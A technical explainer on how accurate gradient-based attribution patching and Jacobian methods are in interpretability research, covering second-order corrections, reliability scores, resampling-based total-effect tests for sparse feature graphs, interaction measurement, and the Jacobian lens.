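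When a sigmoid's input falls from 2 to 0, its output falls from 0.881 to 0.5, a change of −0.381. The slope at 2 is 0.105, so the linear approximation gives −0.210. The second derivative there is −0.080, so the second-order term adds $\tfrac12 \times (-0.080) \times 4 = -0.160$ and brings the approximation to −0.370. The remainder is −0.011, within its bound of 0.053.

For a larger change, the same correction makes the estimate worse. If the input falls from 2 to −4, the output changes by −0.863. The linear estimate is −0.630 and the corrected one is −2.069. The corrected estimate overshoots because the quadratic term has grown ninefold while the sigmoid has levelled out.

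The formula applies to a single layer if $M$ is one output feature's score before any TopK step. For an MLP without gates and a change $\delta_j$ to one input feature, the quadratic term is

$$\tfrac12\, \delta_j^2 \sum_n o_{in}\, \sigma''(z_n)\, r_{nj}^2$$

where $z_n$ is neuron $n$'s value before the activation function, and $r_{nj}$ and $o_{in}$ are the rates into and out of the neuron, as before. This needs only the numbers behind the Jacobian and the second derivative of $\sigma$. With ReLU, that derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the correction is zero even when the forecast is badly wrong.

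### Correcting attribution patching

The Hessian with respect to an activation with 1,000 entries has a million entries, but the quadratic term needs only the vector $H\delta$. A program can compute this vector by taking the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiating the result. Zhang and Wang call this a Hessian-vector-product correction. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

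For large changes, they split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps, recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. This shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. For the sigmoid going from 2 to −4, five steps give −0.884, which is much closer to the true −0.863 than the single-step estimate.

The main tests estimated how patching individual attention heads changes the log-probability of the correct next token, across five model families and three tasks. In indirect-object identification, the model names the recipient of a gift, and Zhang and Wang swapped the names in the prompt. In *greater-than*, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", and in factual recall it completes a statement of fact. For these last two tasks, Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one. The table gives the average error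 on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Linear | One step | Five steps | Slope averaged at 10 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
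| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On indirect objects, five steps remove most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to changes too large for a second-order expansion to approximate well, as in the longer sigmoid example.

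Correction barely reduces the error on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B. The same is true of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, where five steps reduce the error only from 60.8% to 56.9%. Curvature alone doesn't explain this well. For a single head, both the multi-step correction and the averaged slope should converge on the true effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, averaging the slope at 35 points left an error of 18.5%, slightly more than at 10 points. Either the score bends very sharply between the sample points, or the gradients correspond to a slightly different intervention from the one measured. In both cases, a few more steps may not make a gradient reliable.

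### Flagging unreliable estimates

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

which is the size of the correction relative to the forecast. A high score means that the forecast is unreliable. For the sigmoid going from 2 to 0 it is 0.76, close to the actual error of 0.81 times the forecast.

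The score was tested on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see how well it identified estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. These included 89% of the bad ones (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). Out of 1,000 estimates, about 400 would be flagged, 144 of them correctly, and about 18 bad estimates would be among the 600 that pass. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose which estimates to check, but a flag alone is weak evidence that an estimate is bad. The score also works for choosing what to correct. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the heads that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

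The score is particularly problematic for sparse Jacobians because it divides by the forecast, which makes it undefined when the slope is zero. Zhang and Wang set it to infinity in that case, which flags the estimate. In a ReLU layer, this flags every entry that is exactly zero and doesn't show which to check first.

Li derived a related check for TopK features, where the main risk is that a small error puts a feature on the wrong side of the cutoff. If a feature's predicted distance from the cutoff exceeds the sum of the largest possible errors in its own score and its nearest competitor's, the prediction about whether it is active must be right. On held-out text, between 59% and 87% of predictions passed the check, and all of those were correct. The guarantee requires a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes along the whole path. Li estimated this bound from only three points, so the lack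 of errors is an observed result rather than a proven one.

### Curvature inside the layer and after it

Attribution patching usually measures an effect on the model's final output, whereas a claim about a sparse layer concerns the layer's own outputs. The chain rule separates the two. If the layer computes $y = f(x)$ and the rest of the network turns $y$ into a score $M(y)$, the quadratic form for the whole path is

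$$(J\delta)^\top H_M\, (J\delta) \;+\; \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial y_i}\; \delta^\top H_{f_i}\, \delta$$

where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, $H_M$ is the Hessian of the rest of the network and $H_{f_i}$ is that of the layer's output $i$. The first term is the curvature that the change meets after leaving the layer. The second is the layer's own curvature, weighted by how strongly the score responds to each output. If the layer is exactly linear, the second term vanishes and the first remains.

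Zhang and Wang argue that most of the linearization error arises downstream of the patched component. In three models, the curvature of the final score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. They conclude that fixes limited to the patched component, in which they include AtP\* and GIM, can't remove the main error.

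That comparison leaves out a factor, however. For one neuron with input $z$ and output $h = \sigma(z)$,

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = M'(h)\,\sigma''(z) + M''(h)\,\sigma'(z)^2$$

The activation function's curvature is multiplied by $M'(h)$, which measures how strongly the score responds to that neuron, before it contributes to the total. This response varies a lot between neurons, so $\sigma''$ alone could correlate poorly with the total even if all the curvature were local. The same problem affects the 750% error, because the correction tested was $\tfrac12\sigma''(z)\delta^2$, which leaves out the neuron's influence.

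Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the activation function causes much of the linearization error for single neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched a neuron's input and 4% when they patched its output. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35% and 6%. Patching the output bypasses only the activation function, so most of the 35% seems to arise at the neuron itself. The conclusion about downstream curvature is safer for attention heads, because they patched each head's output and all the nonlinearity comes after it.

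Farnik and colleagues found that the MLP is nearly linear between features, but a gradient may still mispredict a feature's effect on the model's answer. Large errors in attribution patching may come from later layers, so they don't show that the layer being studied is nonlinear. A researcher judging a layer should therefore measure that layer's outputs directly.

The outcome measured matters just as much for SAE features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 and compared the gradient forecasts with the true effects on the model's output. The correlation was at least 0.9996 before any correction. But in Li's experiments, the usual forecast for the next SAE's features was poor, mostly because TopK selected different features. Li proves that forecasting every feature's score and then reapplying TopK is exact if the transformer block is linear along the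 change, so any error that remains comes from the block's curvature. Gradients can therefore forecast a feature's effect on the model's output almost perfectly and still estimate the edges between features poorly.

### What the errors do to a graph

Attribution patching became popular even though its estimates were known to be rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an early test on a small model that completes Python documentation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 between estimated and measured effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy inferred from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that the method overstates effects about twofold. The slope alone doesn't support this, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation would give about the same slope. Better evidence comes from the outlying edges, where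 they traced the effect along the path and found that it flattened out. On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates still recovered known circuits better than a much slower search by activation patching.

A ranking can be good overall and still place an important component too low. Zhang and Wang's example is L4H11, an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words in the indirect-object task. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by true effect. The gradient estimates its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765, which drops it to 27th, so a graph of the 20 strongest heads would leave it out. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged its estimate.

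The 20-head graph drawn from plain gradients includes 19 of the true top 20 heads. But the missing head performs a distinct step, so an explanation based on the graph would omit how the model notices the repeated name. On *greater-than* the ranking is poor, with only 49% of the top 20 heads matching the true ones. Five correction steps raised this to 54%.

The accuracy of gradient estimates can also differ between models that do the same job, so it needs to be checked on each model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions? (2026)* applied attribution patching to two robot-control models and changed words in their instructions. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, for π0.5. When a direction word was reversed, the gradient estimate was near zero at several layers of π0.5 where the true effect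 was strongly negative.

### Averaging the slope along a path

The last column of the earlier table comes from integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Their example is $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the linear forecast attributes none of the output to $x$. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

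In practice a program samples the slope at a few points, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on where they are. For a sigmoid whose input goes from 2 to 0, taking the slope at the end of each of five equal intervals gives an estimated change of −0.409, while taking it at the middle of each gives −0.381, which is correct to three decimal places. *What Drives Representation Steering? (2026)* notes that with n points the midpoint error falls as 1/n² and the endpoint error only as 1/n, for the same amount of computation.

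Path averaging also removes most of the remaining error in Li's forecasts between SAE features. On SAEs that Li trained, the median error after reselection, pooled over interventions of different sizes, was 1.7% with the slope at the starting point and below 0.001% with slopes averaged at five points. The average is this accurate because the transformer block between those SAEs is smooth and reselection accounts for the jumps.

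When only one component changes, integrated gradients converge to the exact effect that activation patching measures, so the extra computation they need is hard to justify. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, whereas measuring the true effect of one change takes one extra forward pass. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging gradients at ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. Patching every head exactly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt, less than a tenth of the work.

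The second-order correction has the same problem if it runs separately for each head. It saves time only when one calculation serves many heads, and Zhang and Wang describe a way to read every head's correction from a single product $H\delta$. Their one-step runs took between 2.4 and 29 hours on models with at least 8 billion parameters. However, when $\delta$ contains the changes to all the heads, each head's share of $H\delta$ includes its interactions with the others, so it doesn't give the correction for changing that head alone.

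Integrated gradients can also change all the inputs together, which affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ on a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. The smaller value is $x_1$ throughout, so the method gives $x_1$ all the credit and $x_2$ none. But setting $x_2$ alone to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A graph drawn from these scores would therefore omit the edge from $x_2$, even though the output depends on it.

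### Flat regions

A zero slope can occur with or without curvature. Researchers often score a patch by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any change and can't be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where its slope is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness (2024)* points out that every linear estimate of a patch's effect is therefore zero. But the KL divergence curves upwards from that point, so a second-order term is still informative.

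In a flat region, neither the slope nor the curvature helps estimate the effect of a large change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) states that second-order methods remain informative when gradients vanish, and gives the function $\log(1 + e^x)$ at very negative $x$ as a case that gradients miss. At $x = -10$, however, the function's slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045. If $x$ rises from −10 to 5, the linear forecast of the change in the function is 0.0007, the second-order forecast is 0.006, and the true change is 5.007. HETA also masks each token and measures the result. Masking is a finite change, so it can detect such an effect without derivatives.

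The toy layer shows the same thing with ReLU. At $(3, 0)$, the linear forecast missed the increase of 4 in $y_1$ from raising $x_2$ to 3, and the curvature there is zero too. Splitting the change into five steps gives 3.6, because three of the steps start beyond the kink at $x_2 = 1$. This works only because the method evaluates the layer far from the starting value of $x_2$, and a single evaluation at $x_2 = 3$ would give the exact answer.

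Multi-step and path methods can also miss a narrow transition if no sample point falls inside it. So a near-zero second-order correction is good evidence against strong curvature at the starting point, but not evidence that the edge is absent.

### Using a few exact measurements

When there are too many components to measure, exact measurements of a few can show how wrong the forecasts for the rest are. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes a method called Guided-AP. On one prompt, it measures a small sample of components chosen to represent both large and small forecasts. It adds the median error in this sample to every unchecked forecast. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest forecasts.

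This works because many errors on a prompt have the same sign. When 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B were measured, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent entirely on checking the largest forecasts. A sample of only 32 or 64 neurons was enough for most of the gain, but it has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest forecasts instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

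Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in two Qwen models, the researchers measured each head's typical error on calibration prompts and used it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall, where curvature corrections had helped little in other models. On indirect objects, it increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The researchers suspect that the calibration data were biased, since they came mostly from cases with large forecasts. They estimate that the correction must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves more computation than the calibration takes.

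An even simpler correction multiplies all the forecasts by one number. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, using interventions that changed several of 32 internal activations at once. For large changes the model saturated, so the gradients overestimated the effects, with $R^2 = 0.818$ against the measured responses. Fitting a single scaling factor raised $R^2$ to 0.960 on interventions not used for the fit, and eight measurements were enough to fit a factor that reached 0.948. Estimating the effects afresh from 72 measurements, with a method that favours sparse solutions, gave only a slightly higher $R^2$ of 0.969, so the gradients had the relative sizes of the effects almost right.

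One scaling factor is enough only if all the forecasts are wrong in the same proportion. Erramilli proposes checking this on held-out interventions and, if the error stays high, moving to a richer correction, such as a separate factor for each group of components. Scaling can't restore a missing edge, because a zero slope multiplied by any factor is still zero. Guided-AP's shift can't identify a missing edge either, since it moves every unmeasured forecast by the same amount, but the shift can improve an estimate of the sum of thousands of small, ignored effects.

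The most useful exact measurements for a sparse graph are therefore those of a random sample of the edges it leaves out. Suppose a researcher draws 300 absent edges at random from many tokens, makes a realistic change to each input and finds no effect above the threshold. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the absent edges were left out by mistake. A Jacobian SAE has 1,024 active pairs per token, so this is at most about ten mistakes per token. In Farnik and colleagues' Pythia-70m layer, a change of 1 had a large effect despite a near-zero slope in 2.1% of all pairs, so a sample of 300 absent edges would be expected to contain at least six such pairs.

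## Testing joint changes and different inputs

Testing absent edges one at a time can miss a dependence that appears only when two inputs change together, as in the AND. With 32 active input features, there are 32 single removals, 496 pairs and over four billion subsets to test per token. Li reran the block for 48 interventions in 2.9 milliseconds. At that speed, testing every pair would take about 30 milliseconds per token, and testing every subset would take about three days. A researcher can therefore test every pair on a sample of tokens, but not every subset.

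However, we can check a sparse graph without knowing which subset matters, by jointly changing everything the graph leaves out and seeing whether the output changes.

### Resampling everything outside the graph

Suppose a graph says that an output $f$ depends only on a set of inputs $P$. Call the remaining inputs $R$. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a token from the data and compute the output from its feature values.
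2. Keep the values in $P$, replace all the values in $R$ with a fresh draw from the data, and compute the output again.
3. Square the difference between the two outputs, repeat for $N$ tokens, and take half the average.
4. Divide by the variance of the output.

If $\tilde{x}_R$ is the fresh draw, the result is

$$\hat{T}_R = \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( f(x_P^{(n)}, x_R^{(n)}) - f(x_P^{(n)}, \tilde{x}_R^{(n)}) \Big)^2$$

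The factor of one half is there because two independent draws from a distribution with variance $v$ have an expected squared difference of $2v$. The formula therefore estimates the share of the output's variance that remains when $P$ is fixed:

$$T_R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_P)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In sensitivity analysis, this is Sobol's total-effect index for the group $R$. It includes every effect of the ignored inputs, whether they act alone, with each other or with $P$. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight ways of estimating the index on randomly generated functions. Jansen's two-sample formula, given above, was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the index.

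For example, let three inputs each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and let

$$y = 2x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

When $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, the Jacobian's only non-zero entry is for $x_1$, and switching on either of the other two inputs alone does not change the output. A researcher who tested only there would claim $P = \{x_1\}$. The resampling test keeps $x_1$ and redraws the other two inputs. The ReLU term is 1 a quarter of the time, so the two outputs differ by 1 in $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ of the pairs. Half the mean squared difference is therefore 0.1875. Dividing by the variance of $y$, which is 1.1875, gives $T_R = 0.158$, so the claimed graph leaves out 16% of the variance.

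Adding $x_2$ to $P$ lowers the share only to 0.105, because $x_3$ still matters whenever $x_2$ is on. Adding both lowers it to zero.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, prove that $T_R$ is also the relative squared error of the best possible approximation that uses only $P$, so no graph restricted to those inputs can have a smaller error. Simpler approximations usually have larger errors. In the example, the best approximation is $2x_1 + 0.25$, with an error of 16%. Setting the ignored inputs to their averages of 0.5 gives $2x_1$, with an error of 21%.

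The share is an average over the data, so rare effects barely change it. If each input in the example is on for only 1% of tokens, $T_R$ falls to about 0.0025. The output still changes by 1 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both on, but that happens on one token in 10,000, and the output differs in only about one resampled pair in 5,000. A researcher should therefore report the largest differences along with the share, and oversample tokens where the ignored features are active.

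The number of ignored inputs doesn't affect how many runs the test takes. Each output has its own $P$, though, so each needs its own resampled runs.

### Correlated features

When inputs are independent, a group's index is at most the sum of its members' indices. A researcher can therefore resample the ignored inputs one at a time, and if their indices sum to nearly zero, the group as a whole also has almost no effect. This works even for the AND, because the average includes starting points where the other input is on.

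Correlation breaks this rule. Hart and Gremaud give an example with five normally distributed inputs:

$$f = 20x_1 + 16x_2 + 12x_3 + 10x_4 + 4x_5$$

At the strongest correlations considered, the index is 0.0087 for $x_1$ and 0.0196 for $x_2$, although these two inputs have the largest coefficients. Their joint index is 0.4228. The other inputs nearly determine $x_1$, so leaving it out loses little information. Leaving out both loses much more, because neither is then available to help predict the other.

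The low index for $x_1$ depends on how the fresh values are drawn. The definition of $T_R$ uses a conditional draw, which takes $R$ from data points where $P$ has the same values. If $x_1$ is instead redrawn from any random data point, half the mean squared difference is 400, or 24% of the output's variance. This is nearly 30 times the conditional figure.

The conditional and random draws test different claims. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and the layer computes $y = x_2$. For the wrong graph $P = \{x_1\}$, the conditional draw gives 0 because $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly on real data. The random draw gives 1 because it varies the two inputs separately, which shows that the output depends only on $x_2$. A claim about how the layer computes its output therefore needs the random draw. However, the random draw also creates input combinations that the model never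 encounters, and a large difference on those may be irrelevant to its behaviour. If the two results disagree, part of the graph's apparent success comes from correlations in the data.

Few tokens have exactly the same SAE feature values in $P$, so a conditional draw has to use close matches. A random draw can leave more or fewer than $k$ features active. Choosing a replacement token with as many active features outside $P$ as the original token keeps the total at $k$.

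### How large the interactions are

Resampling shows whether a graph has left out inputs, but not how the inputs it keeps combine. If their effects add up, a researcher can describe the output one edge at a time. Otherwise, the researcher also has to describe how pairs or larger groups of inputs act together.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of SAE features depart from additivity. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a score for the language model's behaviour. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a model of this score to 256 of them, and tested it on the other 128. Their measure is the share of the score's variance across subsets that a sum of single-feature effects does not predict.

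The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B it was 2.2%. The share rose to 12.0% when Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 directions at random within the same subspace, so the SAE's choice of directions accounts for much of the additivity. Adding a term for each pair of directions raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996. In an experiment that combined several steering directions on a set of hard exam questions, the correlation rose more, from 0.587 to 0.779.

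These scores come from the model's final behaviour, so they include interactions that arise in later layers.

Erramilli estimates interactions between pairs of components without testing each pair separately. The method changes many components at once and fits a regression with one column for each component and one for each product of two components, which the paper calls a lifted basis. For 64 components, this gives 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 coefficients. In a simulated system where only four coefficients were non-zero, a fitting method that favours sparse solutions found the right pairs and predicted the effects of new interventions well with 64 to 72 measurements. Models without product terms explained less than half the variance, however many measurements they had. The method saves measurements only when most interactions are absent. If all 496 pairs of 32 features interacted, a researcher would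 need about as many measurements as coefficients.

Erramilli found that pair terms were needed in GPT-2 Small. The experiment used the indirect-object task and three groups of attention heads known from earlier work. Primary heads write the correct name, backup heads take over when those fail, and negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have copied. The score is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. Removing the primary heads lowered the score by 0.463 and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

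The primary-negative interaction mattered more than the primary-backup interaction for predicting the effects of removing random subsets of heads. An additive model had an $R^2$ of 0.752. Adding a primary-backup term raised this only to 0.774, while adding a primary-negative term raised it to 0.887. The negative heads have little to suppress once the primary heads are gone, so the effect of removing the negative heads depends heavily on whether the primary heads are present. The primary-backup interaction is strongest when both groups are completely removed, and few random subsets include nearly all of both groups. How much an interaction matters therefore depends on which joint changes the researcher samples.

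Pair terms made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B. Erramilli moved the model's activations along eight directions that separate harmful prompts from benign ones, one in each of eight layers, and measured its tendency to refuse. An additive model with calibrated gains had an $R^2$ of 0.9829, and adding all 28 pairwise products raised it to 0.9835. The average error did not improve, though the 95% interval included reductions of up to 5.65%. The two experiments also differed in task, components and kind of change, so this result doesn't show that larger models have fewer interactions.

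The choice of features can also create or remove an interaction. Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into a transformer, to build a detector for the letter A followed by B. An additive model was exact when the detector's output was included as a feature. For the same program with only the detector's two inputs as features, an additive model explained about half the variance, and adding the product of the inputs made it exact again.

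Researchers can also train a dictionary to have fewer interactions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, relatives of SAEs, on a small model that writes children's stories. When training penalized pairwise interactions, the largest feature alone preserved a significant share of the model's performance. The paper calls these crosscoders "computationally sparse", by which it means that interactions between features are weak, not that a graph has few edges.

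### Growth of the union graph

The edges into an output in the union graph are a natural candidate for $P$ in the resampling test. To build this graph, a researcher goes through the tokens in random order, computes the Jacobian at each, and adds every entry above the threshold to a list. Plotting the number of distinct edges into each output against the number of tokens shows whether the list is close to complete.

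If an output always uses the same 16 inputs, the curve levels off at 16. The earlier selector with 15 address bits also has at most 16 local edges, but its curve keeps climbing. If every address is equally likely, the expected number of its 32,768 data values that have appeared as edges is

| Tokens sampled | Data values with an edge |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 985 |
| 10,000 | 8,618 |
| 100,000 | 31,219 |

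The average number of edges per token is the same in every row, so it gives no hint of this growth.

The Good-Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species, can estimate how many new edges the next token will add. It is the number of edges seen on exactly one token, divided by the number of tokens. For the selector after 10,000 tokens, this is about 7,370 / 10,000, or 0.74. A low value means that new edges are rare, but many rare edges may still be missing. For example, an edge that appears once in a million tokens will probably be absent from a sample of 100,000.

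Some growth in the number of edges is unrelated to selection. An entry that fluctuates around the threshold will eventually cross it, so it helps to count a new edge only when the entry reaches, say, twice the threshold. Two SAE features can also have an edge only when both are active, and most pairs are rarely active together. In Farnik and colleagues' data, half the pairs occurred together on at most six tokens. It is more informative to take pairs that have been active together ten times without an edge and count how many gain one later. If the layer's edges are fixed and its slopes are stable, almost none should gain one.

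Indirect evidence suggests that different inputs use different parts of a network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, contributed to its top prediction on 50,000 images. In deeper layers, fewer channels mattered for any one image, but describing the average contributions for all the image classes took more independent components. We would expect this if each class used its own small set of channels. It could also happen if the classes used the same channels in different proportions, so this result doesn't replace a count of edges.

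### What an average Jacobian hides

Averaging the Jacobians over many tokens summarizes them compactly but can hide edges. The function $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ has a slope of −1 for negative $x$ and +1 for positive $x$, so its average slope over a range symmetric about zero is zero, even though $x$ completely determines the output.

Averaging absolute values, as Farnik and colleagues did, prevents this cancellation but still hides rare edges. In the selector, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each data value at only one address in 32,768. The average is therefore 0.00003, below the 0.01 threshold, although the output uses every data value. Researchers should therefore also record each entry's largest absolute value and the share of tokens on which it exceeds the threshold.

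Averaging squared slopes prevents cancellation too, and it gives an upper limit on the total-effect index. If the inputs are independent and $\nu_j$ is the mean squared slope in $x_j$, then

$$T_j \le C_j\, \frac{\nu_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The constant $C_j$ depends only on the distribution of $x_j$. The factor $1/\pi^2$ in the earlier bound is its value when $x_j$ is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) studies the constant for other distributions. It is 1 for a standard normal input. For the sum of two such inputs, the bound on each input's index is one half, which is the exact value. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the bound to averages that weight some parts of the range more than others.

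### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use averaged Jacobians for a different purpose. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation vector from the middle of a language model into words. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write it as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average runs over prompts, positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's own output step, which gives each word a probability. The top words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

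Barez and colleagues note that earlier lenses mainly estimate the next word, while the J-lens describes influence on outputs and its directions are also useful for interventions. Its readings are mostly limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are most informative in layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

A slope describes small changes, so it isn't obvious that an average of slopes should say anything about a whole activation vector. Yan and colleagues justify this step with an identity due to Charles Stein. In one dimension, let $h$ have density $p$ and integrate by parts:

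$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh$$

If $h$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $p'(h) = -\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)/\sigma^2$, which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. In many dimensions, the average Jacobian likewise equals the matrix of the best linear fit over the whole distribution.

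The argument requires $f$ to be differentiable and to grow slowly enough for the boundary terms to vanish. The density of $h$ must be smooth and positive everywhere, and the final equality also requires $h$ to be normally distributed. SAE feature values meet neither condition, since they are never negative and mostly zero. The average slope can then be far from the slope of the best-fitting line. For example, if $h$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and $f(h) = h^2$, the average slope is 2 and the best-fitting line has a slope of 4.

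Even when the identity holds, the best linear fit can miss a dependence. If $x$ is standard normal, the average slope of $|x|$ and the slope of its best linear fit are both zero, and the line explains none of the variance. The identity therefore supports using the J-lens as a linear summary, but a zero in an averaged Jacobian doesn't show that the output is independent of that input.

Yan and colleagues separate the error that no linear map can avoid from the bias caused by non-normal activations. They find that both shrink on Qwen3-8B as the layer gets closer to the model's output, and offer this as an explanation for the lens's failures in early layers. Their formula for the total error adds the squared error in the output to the squared size of a difference between two slope matrices. These terms have different units, and their sum is generally correct only if the activations' coordinates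 are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Otherwise the second term has to be weighted by the activations' covariance.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. When the lens was built from only the top 20% of pairs, it read out the expected intermediate concept in an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7 with all pairs. Using only the top 1% lowered the average to 16.5. The bottom 80% of pairs seem to add mostly noise, but keeping only the top 1% seems to leave out useful pairs.

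### Fixed dependencies between neurons

A stronger kind of sparsity uses one set of edges for every input. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, by Knittel and Pfister, tests for it between an MLP neuron and the neurons and attention outputs of earlier layers. Each earlier component $s$ adds its activation $c_s$ times a fixed vector $u_s$ to the input of the target neuron, which has input weights $w$. The strength of the dependence is the variance of that contribution:

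$$\mathcal{R}_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2\; \mathrm{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

where $\hat{c}_s$ is the activation after the normalization step. A component scores highly if its vector aligns with the neuron's weights and its activation varies a lot. Knittel and Pfister keep the top-scoring components for each neuron and use the same selection on all text, so the sparsity is fixed and not per input.

This definition is close to the total-effect index. The neuron's input before the activation function is a weighted sum of the components when the normalization factor is held fixed, so the components don't interact. If they are also uncorrelated, the scores of the ignored components add up to exactly the variance that the selection fails to explain. The sum may differ from that variance when the components are correlated, and the ablation test is the better guide in that case.

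In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 10% or more of the components preserved the neurons' inputs well. At 5%, most layers still scored above 0.9 on a measure of how well the masked inputs separate active from inactive neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even 5% can be many edges, though, since a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has more than 42,000 earlier components, and 5% of them is over 2,000.

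Only some of the connections a neuron keeps contribute on a given input. If a neuron keeps 10% of its connections and about 5% of earlier neurons are active on a given token, only about 0.5% of its original connections contribute on that token. Knittel and Pfister checked this by masking all but the most active 5% or 15% of neurons in each earlier layer, and the accuracy of the selected sets hardly changed.

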